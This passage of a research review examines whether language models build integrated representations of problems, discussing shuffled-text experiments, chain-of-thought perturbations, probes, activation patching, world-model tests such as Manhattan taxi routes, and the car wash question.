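A model can also be sensitive to word order without showing it on ordinary sentences. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) point out that "chef", "chopped" and "onion" nearly always mean that the chef did the chopping, so word order adds little. When they swapped the nouns to get sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", a classifier could still tell from BERT's later layers which noun was the subject. The classifier had been trained only on normal sentences, so BERT must have encoded the unlikely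 meaning that the order conveyed. GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, gave similar results.

All of these models are tiny and old by late-2026 standards. The lesson about method still applies, because a model that ignores word order and one that uses it only when necessary will score nearly the same on sentences where order is redundant.

### Shuffled facts

In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) tested LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each question came with two facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and the model had to conclude that A leads to C. Shuffling the words within these facts had little effect on accuracy on science questions from the QASC dataset.

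They tested whether the models restore the word order internally before answering by asking them to write out the original facts. LLaMA 2 succeeded with 10% of the facts and Flan-T5 with 21%, so the researchers concluded that the models could not be restoring the order. This conclusion seems premature, because a model might work out who did what to whom without being able to reproduce the exact sentence. A scrambled sentence also often has several valid reorderings, as Kang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*. Their own test therefore uses fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one correct order.

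A second collection, Bamboogle, gave a more complicated result. Most of its answers are names, dates or numbers. Mehrafarin and colleagues turned these into gibberish, so that a model could no longer answer a "when" question by looking for a date. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words a response shares with the correct answer.

| Model | Normal names, facts in order | Normal names, facts shuffled | Gibberish, facts in order | Gibberish, facts shuffled |
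|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 74 | 63 | 49 | 10 |
| Flan-T5 | 96 | 77 | 97 | 59 |

Shuffling hurt both models' performance far more when the names were gibberish. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that the models had handled shuffled facts by spotting names and dates. But internal restoration would produce the same pattern. A reader can guess where "Paris" belongs in a jumbled sentence because it is a place, but a meaningless string offers no such clue.

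Flan-T5's stability on this collection is also weak evidence that it combines facts. In a version of the test without worked deductions, it scored 94 when given both facts and 95 when given only the second, which usually contained the answer.

### Reading a finished solution

Two studies from May 2026 shuffled the chain of thought instead of the problem. The first, *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), had three open-weight models write out their reasoning on problems from the 2025 AIME, then altered the text and gave it back. The models had to answer immediately after the words "Thus, the answer is". Without any reasoning to read, they got at most 4% right.

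Shuffling the lines changed accuracy on the AIME by at most one point for any model, and no model lost as much as half a point. Shuffling all the words left gpt-oss-120b at 62%, OLMo-3.1-32B at 78% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 90%. The last two scored about the same as with the original text. Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that models process a chain of thought more like an unordered set of constraints than like a proof.

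However, the chain of thought usually contains the answer, often more than once. In the paper's example, the correct answer, 70, appears seven times. A model could find it there without following any of the reasoning. The results for gpt-oss-120b, given as percentages of correct answers, show what happened when the researchers masked parts of the text.

| Masked in the chain of thought | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
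|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| The answer | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| The answer and all letters | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| The answer and all digits | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model had often been reading it from the text. The model still got 73% right with the answer masked, but this may have required only one small step. In the printed example, the line "21+49 = 70" would become "21+49 =" followed by a blank. With the question removed as well, the model still found about two thirds of the masked answers, although a chain of thought may restate the question at the start.

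The fourth row is the best evidence that order can matter. After the answer and all the words were removed, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by another 16 points. Perhaps the model could not identify which calculation originally came last without the words or the original order.

The zero in the last row doesn't show that the prose was irrelevant to the reasoning that produced the answer. AIME answers are numbers, so masking every digit hides the answer and every intermediate result. A mathematician who had to answer immediately from a proof with all its digits blacked out would also fail.

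The model was not just copying the most frequent candidate answer. When the researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer occurred, accuracy on the otherwise unaltered text stayed at 91.3%. The model may have checked the candidates against the calculations, or it may merely have ignored a sentence unrelated to its surroundings.

In the paper's own results, shuffling lines lowered accuracy on competitive programming by 2.5 to 9.6 points, which contradicts its summary's claim that the loss was less than half a point in all three subjects tested. When all the words were shuffled, OLMo's accuracy on those problems fell from 56% to almost zero. The answer to a programming problem is a whole program, so no single line contains it and the order of its parts is essential. These losses are what one would expect if accuracy on the AIME stayed stable largely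 because the models could read off a short answer.

### Blocks of three words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, did more to rule out copying. A Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 model wrote a rationale for each question, and the same model or another from these families had to answer from it. For one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 49.9% without a rationale, 84.2% with the rationale intact, 83.5% with its sentences shuffled, and 69.6% with all its words shuffled.

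To find out how much word order the models needed, Wang and Wei cut the rationale into blocks of $n$ words and shuffled the blocks. They measured the recovery as

$$GR(n) = \frac{A(n) - A_{\text{words}}}{A_{\text{sentences}} - A_{\text{words}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A value of 0 means that the model does no better than with shuffled words, and 1 means that it does as well as with shuffled sentences. Blocks of three words gave 78.3% accuracy, a recovery of 63%. In most settings three words were enough to recover at least half of the gap.

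Even blocks of three words keep two thirds of a text's neighbouring word pairs together. For blocks of $n$ words the share is $(n-1)/n$, so it is a half for blocks of two and four fifths for blocks of five. The recoveries in this pairing were 45%, 63% and 84% for blocks of two, three and five words. The curve therefore looks roughly as it would if each intact pair contributed equally, and it doesn't suggest that anything special happens at three words.

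Hard mathematics problems needed longer blocks. In the most extreme pairing, three-word blocks recovered only 30% of the gap, leaving accuracy at 43.7%, compared with 79.7% for shuffled sentences. Even 20-word blocks recovered less than 90%. A calculation may run over many words, and splitting it does more damage than separating an adjective from its noun.

Copying an explicit answer doesn't explain these results well. On the multiple-choice tests, removing every sentence that declared the answer made little or no difference, and accuracy fell gradually as more text was cut from the end of the rationale. The clues were evidently spread throughout the text. Wikipedia passages on the same topic barely helped, so the model needed more than relevant vocabulary.

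When Wang and Wei cut up the questions in the same way, the models needed much longer blocks, so they depend much more on word order in a problem than in its solution. This is probably because the writer of a rationale has already related the facts to one another and stated the results in short phrases that make sense in any order. If a rationale says that a patient's symptoms "rule out malaria", a reader can use that phrase without knowing how the writer reached that conclusion.

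In both studies, the models wrote each chain of thought in its normal order and the researchers shuffled it afterwards, so neither study shows that a model can produce a solution out of order. The stable scores show that a solution contains a lot of redundancy when only the answer is needed.

### Lookup, memory and recovery

There are at least two ways a model can stay accurate under a perturbation without an integrated representation. It can look up the answer, for example by finding the single sentence about the person at the end of a line, or the one fact that contains the answer. It can also answer from memory. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' study, Flan-T5, whose training had included QASC, correctly answered 79% of the QASC questions without seeing either fact, and LLaMA 2 13B answered 55%. Some of this accuracy comes from general scientific knowledge, but a model that has memorised the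 answer to a particular question can give it however badly the rest of the text is scrambled.

The third way is to convert the altered text back to its familiar form and solve that. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) observed this directly in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K problems, which breaks every word into single letters with noise between them. With thinking mode off, the insertions lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 94.1% to 43.4%.

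The model tried to write out the clean problem in about two thirds of its responses. It solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, close to its accuracy on clean text, and 28% of those it rewrote incorrectly. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters raised its overall accuracy to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. In thinking mode, the same instruction raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

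These results fit the two-stage account of decoding and solving, in which most of the loss occurs at the first stage. The 93% may slightly overstate accuracy at the second stage, because the problems that the model rewrote correctly without help were probably the easier ones. With the instruction, it rewrote far more problems correctly but solved only 76% of those. Qwen3-30B also sorted the rewrites into correct and faulty ones, and may have missed some errors.

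Recovery doesn't always appear in the output. In the remaining third of the responses, the model never wrote out the clean text, yet it still got 33% of them right. When it did rewrite the problem, it produced whole words instead of copying letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model mostly grasps the meaning before it writes the clean version. The same may be true of words with jumbled letters. According to *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), few English words become identical when their inner letters are jumbled, and context usually distinguishes those that do, such as "form" and "from."

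Whether recovering the original text counts as understanding depends on what the model needs to know to do it. A model can remove invisible characters or undo a rail fence cipher without understanding the underlying problem. It is then in the same position as a model that received the clean text, and may solve the problem by a shortcut or by real comprehension. Its stable score is evidence that it can decode the text, which is useful but different from understanding the problem.

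Recovering a sentence from what is plausible is more doubtful evidence of understanding. Given the words "onion", "chopped" and "chef" in random order, a model can use knowledge of kitchens to restore the likely sentence. But this relies on what people usually write, so the model will be wrong whenever the original sentence described something unusual. That happens fairly often in word problems, because the people who write them like to add a twist.

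A model can't reliably restore the order of a story, such as by putting Thomas's lost bills back in their place, without working out how the events relate, which is most of what people mean by understanding the problem. A model that rewrites the reordered story in the right sequence needs to grasp the whole story to do so, even if it then does the arithmetic sequentially, adding up the bills one sentence at a time.

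## What can measurements inside the model add?

A model that has worked out the order of a whole line of people can give the same answer as one that has only looked up a single sentence. Measurements inside the model can help show whether it encodes the rest of the line and whether that information affects its answer.

The results so far are mixed. A small model trained on artificial word problems seems to work out how the quantities in a shuffled problem depend on each other. Other models give directions or predict orbits almost perfectly but still lack a coherent representation of the city or the physics. Three models that failed after trivial rewordings responded very differently from one another when researchers tried to fix the failures by intervening inside the models.

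### Present or used

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values. In the simplest kind, $h$ is the vector for some token at some layer, and the probe estimates the probability that a statement such as "Amy is in front of Carl" is true as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on problems where they know the truth, without changing the model, and then test the probe on new problems. If the probe does well, $h$ contains the information in a form that is easy to read out.

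A complicated probe may do some of the reasoning itself, so researchers often compare its result with that of a probe on an untrained model. Researchers can also mistake one kind of information for another. For example, if a description always lists people from front to back, a probe for position in the line will succeed on a model that encodes only position in the text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that when several descriptions of a situation can be read from the same values, a standard probe can't show which one the model uses.

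To find out which values inside a model it uses, researchers have to change them, either by replacing them (activation patching) or by erasing them. If the answer changes, something in those values mattered, but it may have been the finished answer, as with the patched answer options in the reading tests. A crude change can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the question, so the experiment needs a comparison with an equally large but irrelevant change.

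Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, show that a model can represent information but struggle to use it. They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and, without telling the models about the grid, gave them a long random walk over it, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. In Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and in OLMo 2, the vectors for neighbouring words generally moved closer together as the walk went on, until distances between vectors resembled distances on the grid.

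The models then saw example pairs that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply it to a new word. Even on the 4-by-4 grid, their accuracy was only about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call such representations *inert*, because researchers can decode them but they play no causal role in the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reasoned at length, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The tests of these two models were purely behavioural because the researchers had no access to the closed models' internal values.

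In a September 2026 follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got the open models to use the representations those models had formed from the context. They put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with a new walk and a different assignment of words to cells. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. Yet in the Qwen3 models they examined most closely, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, a probe that identified which words were neighbours did equally well with and without the examples.

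They then removed the information that the probe was reading, by changing each word's vector to

$$h - \Pi\,(h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average vector over all the words, and $\Pi$ keeps only the few directions the probe uses. Afterwards, all words have the same value in those directions, so a word's place on the grid can no longer be read from them. The researchers repeated this until little grid information remained, then compared the damage with the damage from removing random directions. The grid directions mattered more when the prompt contained solved examples.

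So a probe alone would have missed the difference between the two prompts, and accuracy alone would have suggested that the models had no representation of the grid to begin with. The examples did move the representation to different directions in the vector. Perhaps later layers can read it in the new directions but not in the old ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes some failures on questions that need two facts in succession to a mismatch between the layers that represent a fact and the layers that use it in reasoning.

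### One kind of rewording, three patterns of failure

These experiments used artificial tasks. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, April 2026) applied similar tools to the kind of accuracy drop that started the debate. It used 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each with an original and an altered version. The alteration renamed the characters in 341 pairs and changed the number format in 336, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". A "flip" was a problem that a model solved in its original form but failed in its altered form.

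| Model | Flips, new names (%) | Flips, new number format (%) | All flips (%) | Fixed by patching one layer | Fixed by switching off one feed-forward block | Best repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 7.2 |

The flip rates leave out problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the change, so they are not accuracy drops. Some of the flips may have been matched by flips from wrong to right, as with GPT-5-mini on the line problems. The models always chose their most probable next token, which removes random variation between runs, but a tiny change can still alter the choice when two tokens have similar probabilities.

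The rates are also surprisingly high. They are shares of all pairs, so Mistral must have solved at least 63% of the original problems in the number group. A related version of the model scored 44% on the 100 original problems in GSM-Symbolic. The problems and prompts differed, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about the exact figures.

Han, Rizk and Santosh took 60 flips per model and copied internal values from the run on the original problem into the run on the altered one, a layer at a time. This restored the right answer for 43 of Llama's 60 flips, 3 of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. They conclude that Llama's flips pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those of the other two models are spread over many layers.

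The last two columns of the table complicate this picture. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, after attention has brought in the context. Setting the output of a single such block to zero fixed 29 of the Qwen failures that no patch had fixed. Deleting part of a model seems unlikely to help it with a word problem unless many of the wrong answers were close calls that almost any disturbance could reverse. Each failure also had about 30 chances to be reversed, one per layer, and the study did not compare these changes with irrelevant ones of the same size. Llama's failures may be easier to reverse than the others without being more localised.

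The other internal measurements predicted failure only weakly. Han, Rizk and Santosh converted each layer's values into a predicted token and found the first layer where the two runs disagreed. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, this first disagreement came at layer 9.1 on average for flips and 11.6 for stable pairs. Their best index, which tracks whether the disagreement keeps growing from layer to layer, was higher for a random flip than for a random stable pair about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

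Attempts to repair the failures were less successful. Adding a correction to the internal values fixed 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Retraining a few selected layers did no better, and directly editing Qwen's weights slightly reduced its number of correct answers. The researchers count the order of the three correction rates as support for their classification. Llama's lead over Mistral is too large to be chance, but its lead over Qwen could be due to chance.

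These results are evidence against the idea that a single faulty component causes all such drops, because models of similar size responded very differently to the same treatment. They don't show that the models failed for different reasons, since one general weakness, such as a narrow margin between the right answer and the next best, could appear in different places in different models.

A habit of using facts in the order given probably doesn't explain the drops in accuracy. A solver who works through the Thomas problem sentence by sentence will get the same total if the man's name is Martin. Neither kind of rewording in this study moved any sentence, yet accuracy fell. At least some of the drops must therefore have another cause, whether dependence on familiar cues or plain instability.

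### Working out what a problem needs

The most direct evidence that a language model can form an integrated representation of a problem comes from a model much smaller than any of these. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on only artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what its training data contained.

A program generated a network of quantities, some of which depended on others, and described it in simple English with the sentences in random order. One of the easier problems has six sentences about classrooms and backpacks, followed by a question. The solution starts from the fifth and sixth sentences, which give the numbers 17 and 13, then uses the third and the second, but not the first or the fourth. All arithmetic is mod 23, which keeps the numbers small.

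The solutions in the training data contained only the necessary steps, in an order that works. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, the 12-layer model solved over 99% of new problems of that length and 84% of problems with 32 operations. The test problems had different solution structures from the training problems, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps.

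The absence of wasted steps is already informative, because the model has to choose the right first quantity before it writes any working. This quantity must be one that the model can calculate at that point and that the question depends on, perhaps through a chain of several others. A solver who starts at the first sentence and calculates whatever comes up would write many unneeded steps or get stuck at once.

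Ye and colleagues then used probes to look for the plan. At the end of the question, one probe predicted whether a quantity was necessary for the answer. It was 99.6% accurate on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% accurate on problems with 32. Another probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another, directly or through intermediate steps. It was about 99% accurate both for pairs with a dependency and for pairs without one, even before the question appeared and even for quantities irrelevant to the question. A map of all the dependencies in a shuffled problem is very close to a holistic representation as defined here.

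However, for these probes the researchers cut the text off, added the name of the quantity between two special markers, and ran the result through the model. They also slightly adjusted how the model encoded its input. The final marker can attend to the whole problem, so the model may have worked out the dependency when it was given the quantity's name, rather than beforehand. Probes on an untrained model did much worse, which shows that the ability comes from training but doesn't show when the trained model works out the dependency.

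The model's errors give better evidence that it uses the plan. When the researchers asked a new question about an existing problem, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. This mistake was often present before the model wrote its first step. On the harder problems with the question last, the probe had by then labelled 76% to 83% of these unneeded quantities as necessary, although its labels were right for roughly 90% of all quantities. This is still a correlation, because Ye and colleagues did not alter the plan to see whether the solution changed.

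Depth also mattered. A 20-layer model averaged 94% across the tests, compared with 69% for a much wider 4-layer model that was about twice as large. Early layers could identify necessary quantities close to the question, and later layers could identify those further back along the chain. The model seems to trace dependencies sequentially over successive layers, following the structure of the problem rather than the order of the sentences.

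The experiment is limited by its training data. The model saw a huge number of problems with shuffled sentences, so order was never a useful cue, whereas a model trained on ordinary text learns that stories mostly run forwards. The problems also use fixed sentence patterns and require almost no common sense. Ye and colleagues avoid claiming that the findings carry over directly to models such as GPT-4. The experiment does refute the claim that one-way attention and next-token prediction make an integrated representation impossible, but it doesn't show whether the models that failed on Thomas's lost bills had such a representation.

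### Arithmetic from many small rules

A model can also get right answers through a much less orderly process. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written working.

They first used patching to find the parts that matter, replacing the values of one component at a time with those from a different sum. In Llama-3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the total. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes from its input. If $a_n$ is the activity of neuron $n$, and $v_n(r)$ is how strongly it favours the answer $r$, the neurons' combined support for $r$ is roughly

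$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n a_n\, v_n(r)$$

Many of the neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of a single operand, such as whether it was even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this sort, though it counted a 60% overlap as a match. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", rather than a proper algorithm or a table of memorised sums.

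The researchers tested the explanation by switching neurons off. When they switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because several rules support each answer. When they switched off neurons for many of the rules relevant to a particular sum, the model usually got it wrong. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers predicted which sums the model would get worse at after each change.

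The mechanism makes mistakes that ordinary column subtraction wouldn't. If anything, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower. Nikankin and colleagues note that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Good directions without a map

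The most systematic attempt to test for coherence uses only a model's outputs, but it shows what a probe can miss. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "east" or "north". The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal values with 91% accuracy.

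Their *compression* test uses the fact that the streets ahead of a taxi depend on where it is, not on how it got there.

1. Pick an intersection and a destination.
2. Pick two different routes that lead to this intersection, with the same destination.
3. Give each route to the model and find the continuations that it accepts, meaning series of turns in which it gives every turn a probability above 1%.
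4. Look for a continuation that the model accepts after one route but not after the other.
5. Score the pair 1 if there is none and 0 if there is any, and average over many pairs.

The shortest-route model scored 0.10, where a perfect map would score 1. A companion test checks whether the model accepts different continuations at different intersections where it should. The model captured only 20% of the true differences.

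A score of 0.10 sounds worse than it is, because a single discrepancy fails a pair. If a model treated both routes alike at 95% of possible turns, and the test checked 50 such turns independently, the model would score about 0.08. With a 1% threshold, even a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a discrepancy. For this reason, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method without such thresholds.

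But two further results suggest that the problem is more than a few mistakes. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by the routes of another model, trained on random walks through the city. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have to pass over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

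They also forced detours by randomly replacing turns with other legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%, whereas a driver with a map would find a new route. The random-walk model, which had seen far more varied journeys, still completed 74% of its journeys when three quarters of its turns were replaced, although its compression score was only 0.50. So a model can navigate fairly robustly despite an imperfect score.

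Compression is a generalised perturbation test. The researcher takes two texts that lead to the same situation and compares the model's responses to many possible continuations, whereas the usual experiment compares one answer. Vafa and colleagues applied it to language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and scored 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53 according to the study's table, though its text says that none exceeded 40%. All of these models are old, but GPT-4's perfect accuracy and poor consistency show that single answers can mislead.

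Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what a model carries over to a new task. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little more to predict gravitational forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The formulas that best fitted the model's predictions were nonsense, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

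A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the model may not have been able to infer it from positions. But the researchers included two known force values from each test orbit in the extra training, which should supply the missing constant. A version with pairs of bodies of similar mass also failed to produce Newton's law.

It's less clear that the model lacked an integrated picture of the orbits. Kepler had no law of gravitation either, but he described each whole orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The test checks for one particular theory, so a model with a different but coherent representation could fail it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a researcher to specify what to look for.

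Their results on the board game Othello give a better idea of what the models had instead. When they trained one model to output the board after a series of moves, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed exactly the right legal next moves. The model had apparently kept only as much of the position as it needed to predict the next move.

### Can many rules amount to one picture?

A model that uses many small rules may still have a holistic representation. Suppose that three rules contribute to "226 − 68 =". One favours results from 150 to 179, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule is crude, but only 158 satisfies all three. If a model had enough reliable rules of this kind for every subtraction problem, together they would be a correct method of subtraction. Any representation in a neural network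 has to consist of simple parts, so finding the parts doesn't show what they do together.

The definition of a holistic representation also concerns what an internal state encodes, not how the model computes that state. Ye and colleagues' model may work out its dependencies with a bag of heuristics too. A set of rules could encode every relation in a problem if the rules are consistent and cover all the parts.

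In practice they often don't. The orbit model behaved as if it had a different law for each sample, and the shortest-route model failed when a detour took it off familiar routes. The evidence is divided even for the well-studied Othello models. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites one study in which the encoded board influenced the model's moves, and another which found that the model's representation of the game was fragmented. Both could be right if the model encodes the board through many local rules that mostly agree. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, says that the field still lacks a unified theory of the mechanism.

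Researchers could test whether a model has one timeline or separate rules by checking whether its answers change together. Suppose they could find where the model encodes the time of Thomas's loss, and could alter it so that he loses the 10 bills after the payment instead of before. If the model has one timeline, the payment should rise from 20 bills to 25 and, together with it, the final number of $5 bills should fall from 240 to 180. If separate rules produce the two answers, one might change while the other stays the same, leaving two answers that can't both be true.

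Such a test allows for intermediate results, which seems right, because a model might keep the bank, the payment and the exchange consistent but not the walk home. Matsutani and colleagues' experiment is a partial version of this test, since it shows that erasing a representation can damage answers that depend on it. Replacing one fact with another and checking several consequences is harder, because researchers have to locate the fact precisely enough to change nothing else.

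## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different results, so an accuracy drop alone cannot separate explanations that all predict it. Researchers can learn more by adding controls that each remove one difficulty, such as decoding or extra length, and by choosing problems on which a shortcut leads to a particular wrong answer. The two methods work best together, because researchers learn little from a control if a shortcut would also solve the controlled problem.

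### Removing one difficulty at a time

Once Zhuo and colleagues' model had removed the invisible characters from a word problem, it could still have solved the clean text by a shortcut. To test for shortcuts as well as decoding, an experimenter has to use a problem on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer even after decoding. The experimenter could take the Thomas problem with the lost bills moved to the end and spell every word backwards, so that "He lost 10 bills" becomes "eH tsol 10 sllib". The prompt would explain the rule and tell the model to write out the readable text, with the sentences in the order given, before solving it. Decoding would restore the spelling but not the order of events. The correct answer would still be 240, and a solver who keeps a running total in sentence order would still get 290.

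The table shows what each explanation predicts for problems of this kind if it is the only cause of the drop. "Overload" means extra text or earlier working interferes with the current step. "Recovers" means accuracy returns to about its level on the original story.

| Control | Sequential shortcut | Decoding cost | One-way attention | Overload | Unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out the restored text, then solves it | Fails even after a perfect copy | Fails only after a faulty copy | Mostly recovers, because the copy comes after the whole text | No gain, perhaps a loss | Recovers |
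| It solves the restored text in a fresh context | Still fails | Recovers if the copy is right | Fails again if it must answer at once | Recovers | Recovers |
| Filler of equal length is added to the original story | No drop | No drop | No drop | Similar drop | No drop |
| The altered text is repeated | Little change | Small gain at most | Clear gain | No gain, perhaps a loss | Little change |
| The model practises the format on unrelated problems | Little change | Gain if its copies improve | Little change | Little change | Large gain |
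| It is asked about relations the question does not need | Often wrong, even when the main answer is right | Right if the copy is right | Wrong mainly where a later fact bears on an earlier one | Wrong more often in longer texts | Right after practice |

Someone who favours one of these explanations might dispute an entry, so it is best to agree on the table before collecting data. No single row separates all five explanations. For example, moving the restored text to a fresh context should help an overloaded model, while a model limited by one-way attention should lose the benefit of a second copy. Decoding effort and unfamiliar format are the hardest to tell apart, since practice may help with either. If practice raises accuracy even on problems the model already copied perfectly, better decoding can't be the reason.

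Ok and Lee found that putting the passage last lowered scores by 6 to 7 points on the two exams with short passages, and by 21 to 25 points on the two whose passages were about three to four times as long. Length may explain the difference, but the exams also differ in subject and difficulty. Padding the short passages with filler would help show whether length is responsible.

Jiang and Zhai added irrelevant sentences about people who were not in the line. GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%. The total, 29.4%, is not much more than the quarter of its answers that changed when it received the same prompt twice, so the extra text seems to have had little effect on this model.

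An experiment can easily give models too little practice. Ok and Lee gave their models only five solved examples, far less preparation than the students in Knauff and colleagues' experiment received.

### When a shortcut gives a different answer

Some wrong answers, like the 20 in the wine problem, reveal how the solver reached them. In the reordered Thomas problem, an answer of 290 suggests that the solver used the loss last, and 300 suggests that the solver ignored it. An experimenter can work out such numbers in advance and count how many errors match each one.

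*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) used this kind of scoring to investigate why models trained to write down intermediate states only at long intervals were more robust when the researchers tampered with the steps of a problem. The researchers tested whether these models still reasoned step by step but skipped the inserted operations or silently replaced them with the right ones. They calculated which answers each method would produce, and neither reproduced the trend in the models' final answers. They concluded that the models were falling back on pattern recognition, so the robustness was not a sign of better reasoning.

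Impossible problems can also separate the two kinds of processing. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes seven kinds of rewrite for mathematics problems, one of which adds a premise that contradicts the rest. The correct response is that no solution exists, but a model that applies the usual method will produce a number. Producing a number doesn't prove that the model missed the contradiction, though. Most exam questions have answers, so a model may detect the contradiction and treat it as the examiner's mistake.

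### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading chatbots that the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In a later test of 53 models, 42 recommended walking on the first attempt, and only 5 answered correctly in all ten attempts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes one reply that describes the question as trickier than it sounds but still recommends walking.

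Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to measure what drives this answer. They gave six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters a version with a distance of 100 metres, and calculated

$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

from the probabilities of the two words. A positive score means that the model prefers walking, and all six scores were positive. The researchers then replaced either the distance or the goal and compared how far the score moved. In the version of March 2026, they reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal.

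This ratio depends heavily on the replacement text. The reported range comes from replacing the goal with "buy a coffee" and the distance with "100km away", each of which implies the opposite of the original phrase. With the vaguer replacements "take care of something" and "not far from my home", the ratios for the same six models range from 1.2 to 19. A later revision reports both sets of figures and uses the ratio only as a qualitative ranking. That seems right, because there is no clear way to compare the size of a change from a car wash to a coffee with that of a thousandfold increase in distance.

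Their other test is more convincing. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop. A model that understood the problem would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. But in all six models, the preference for walking faded with distance in both cases, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The goal had some effect. Qwen3-4B first preferred driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 10 kilometres for the coffee shop, so needing the car shortened the distance at which it preferred driving but didn't decide the answer.

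These results are good evidence that the models rely on a cue. They don't show whether sentence order matters, because the sentences stayed in place. They also concern the models' immediate judgements, because the researchers read the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning.

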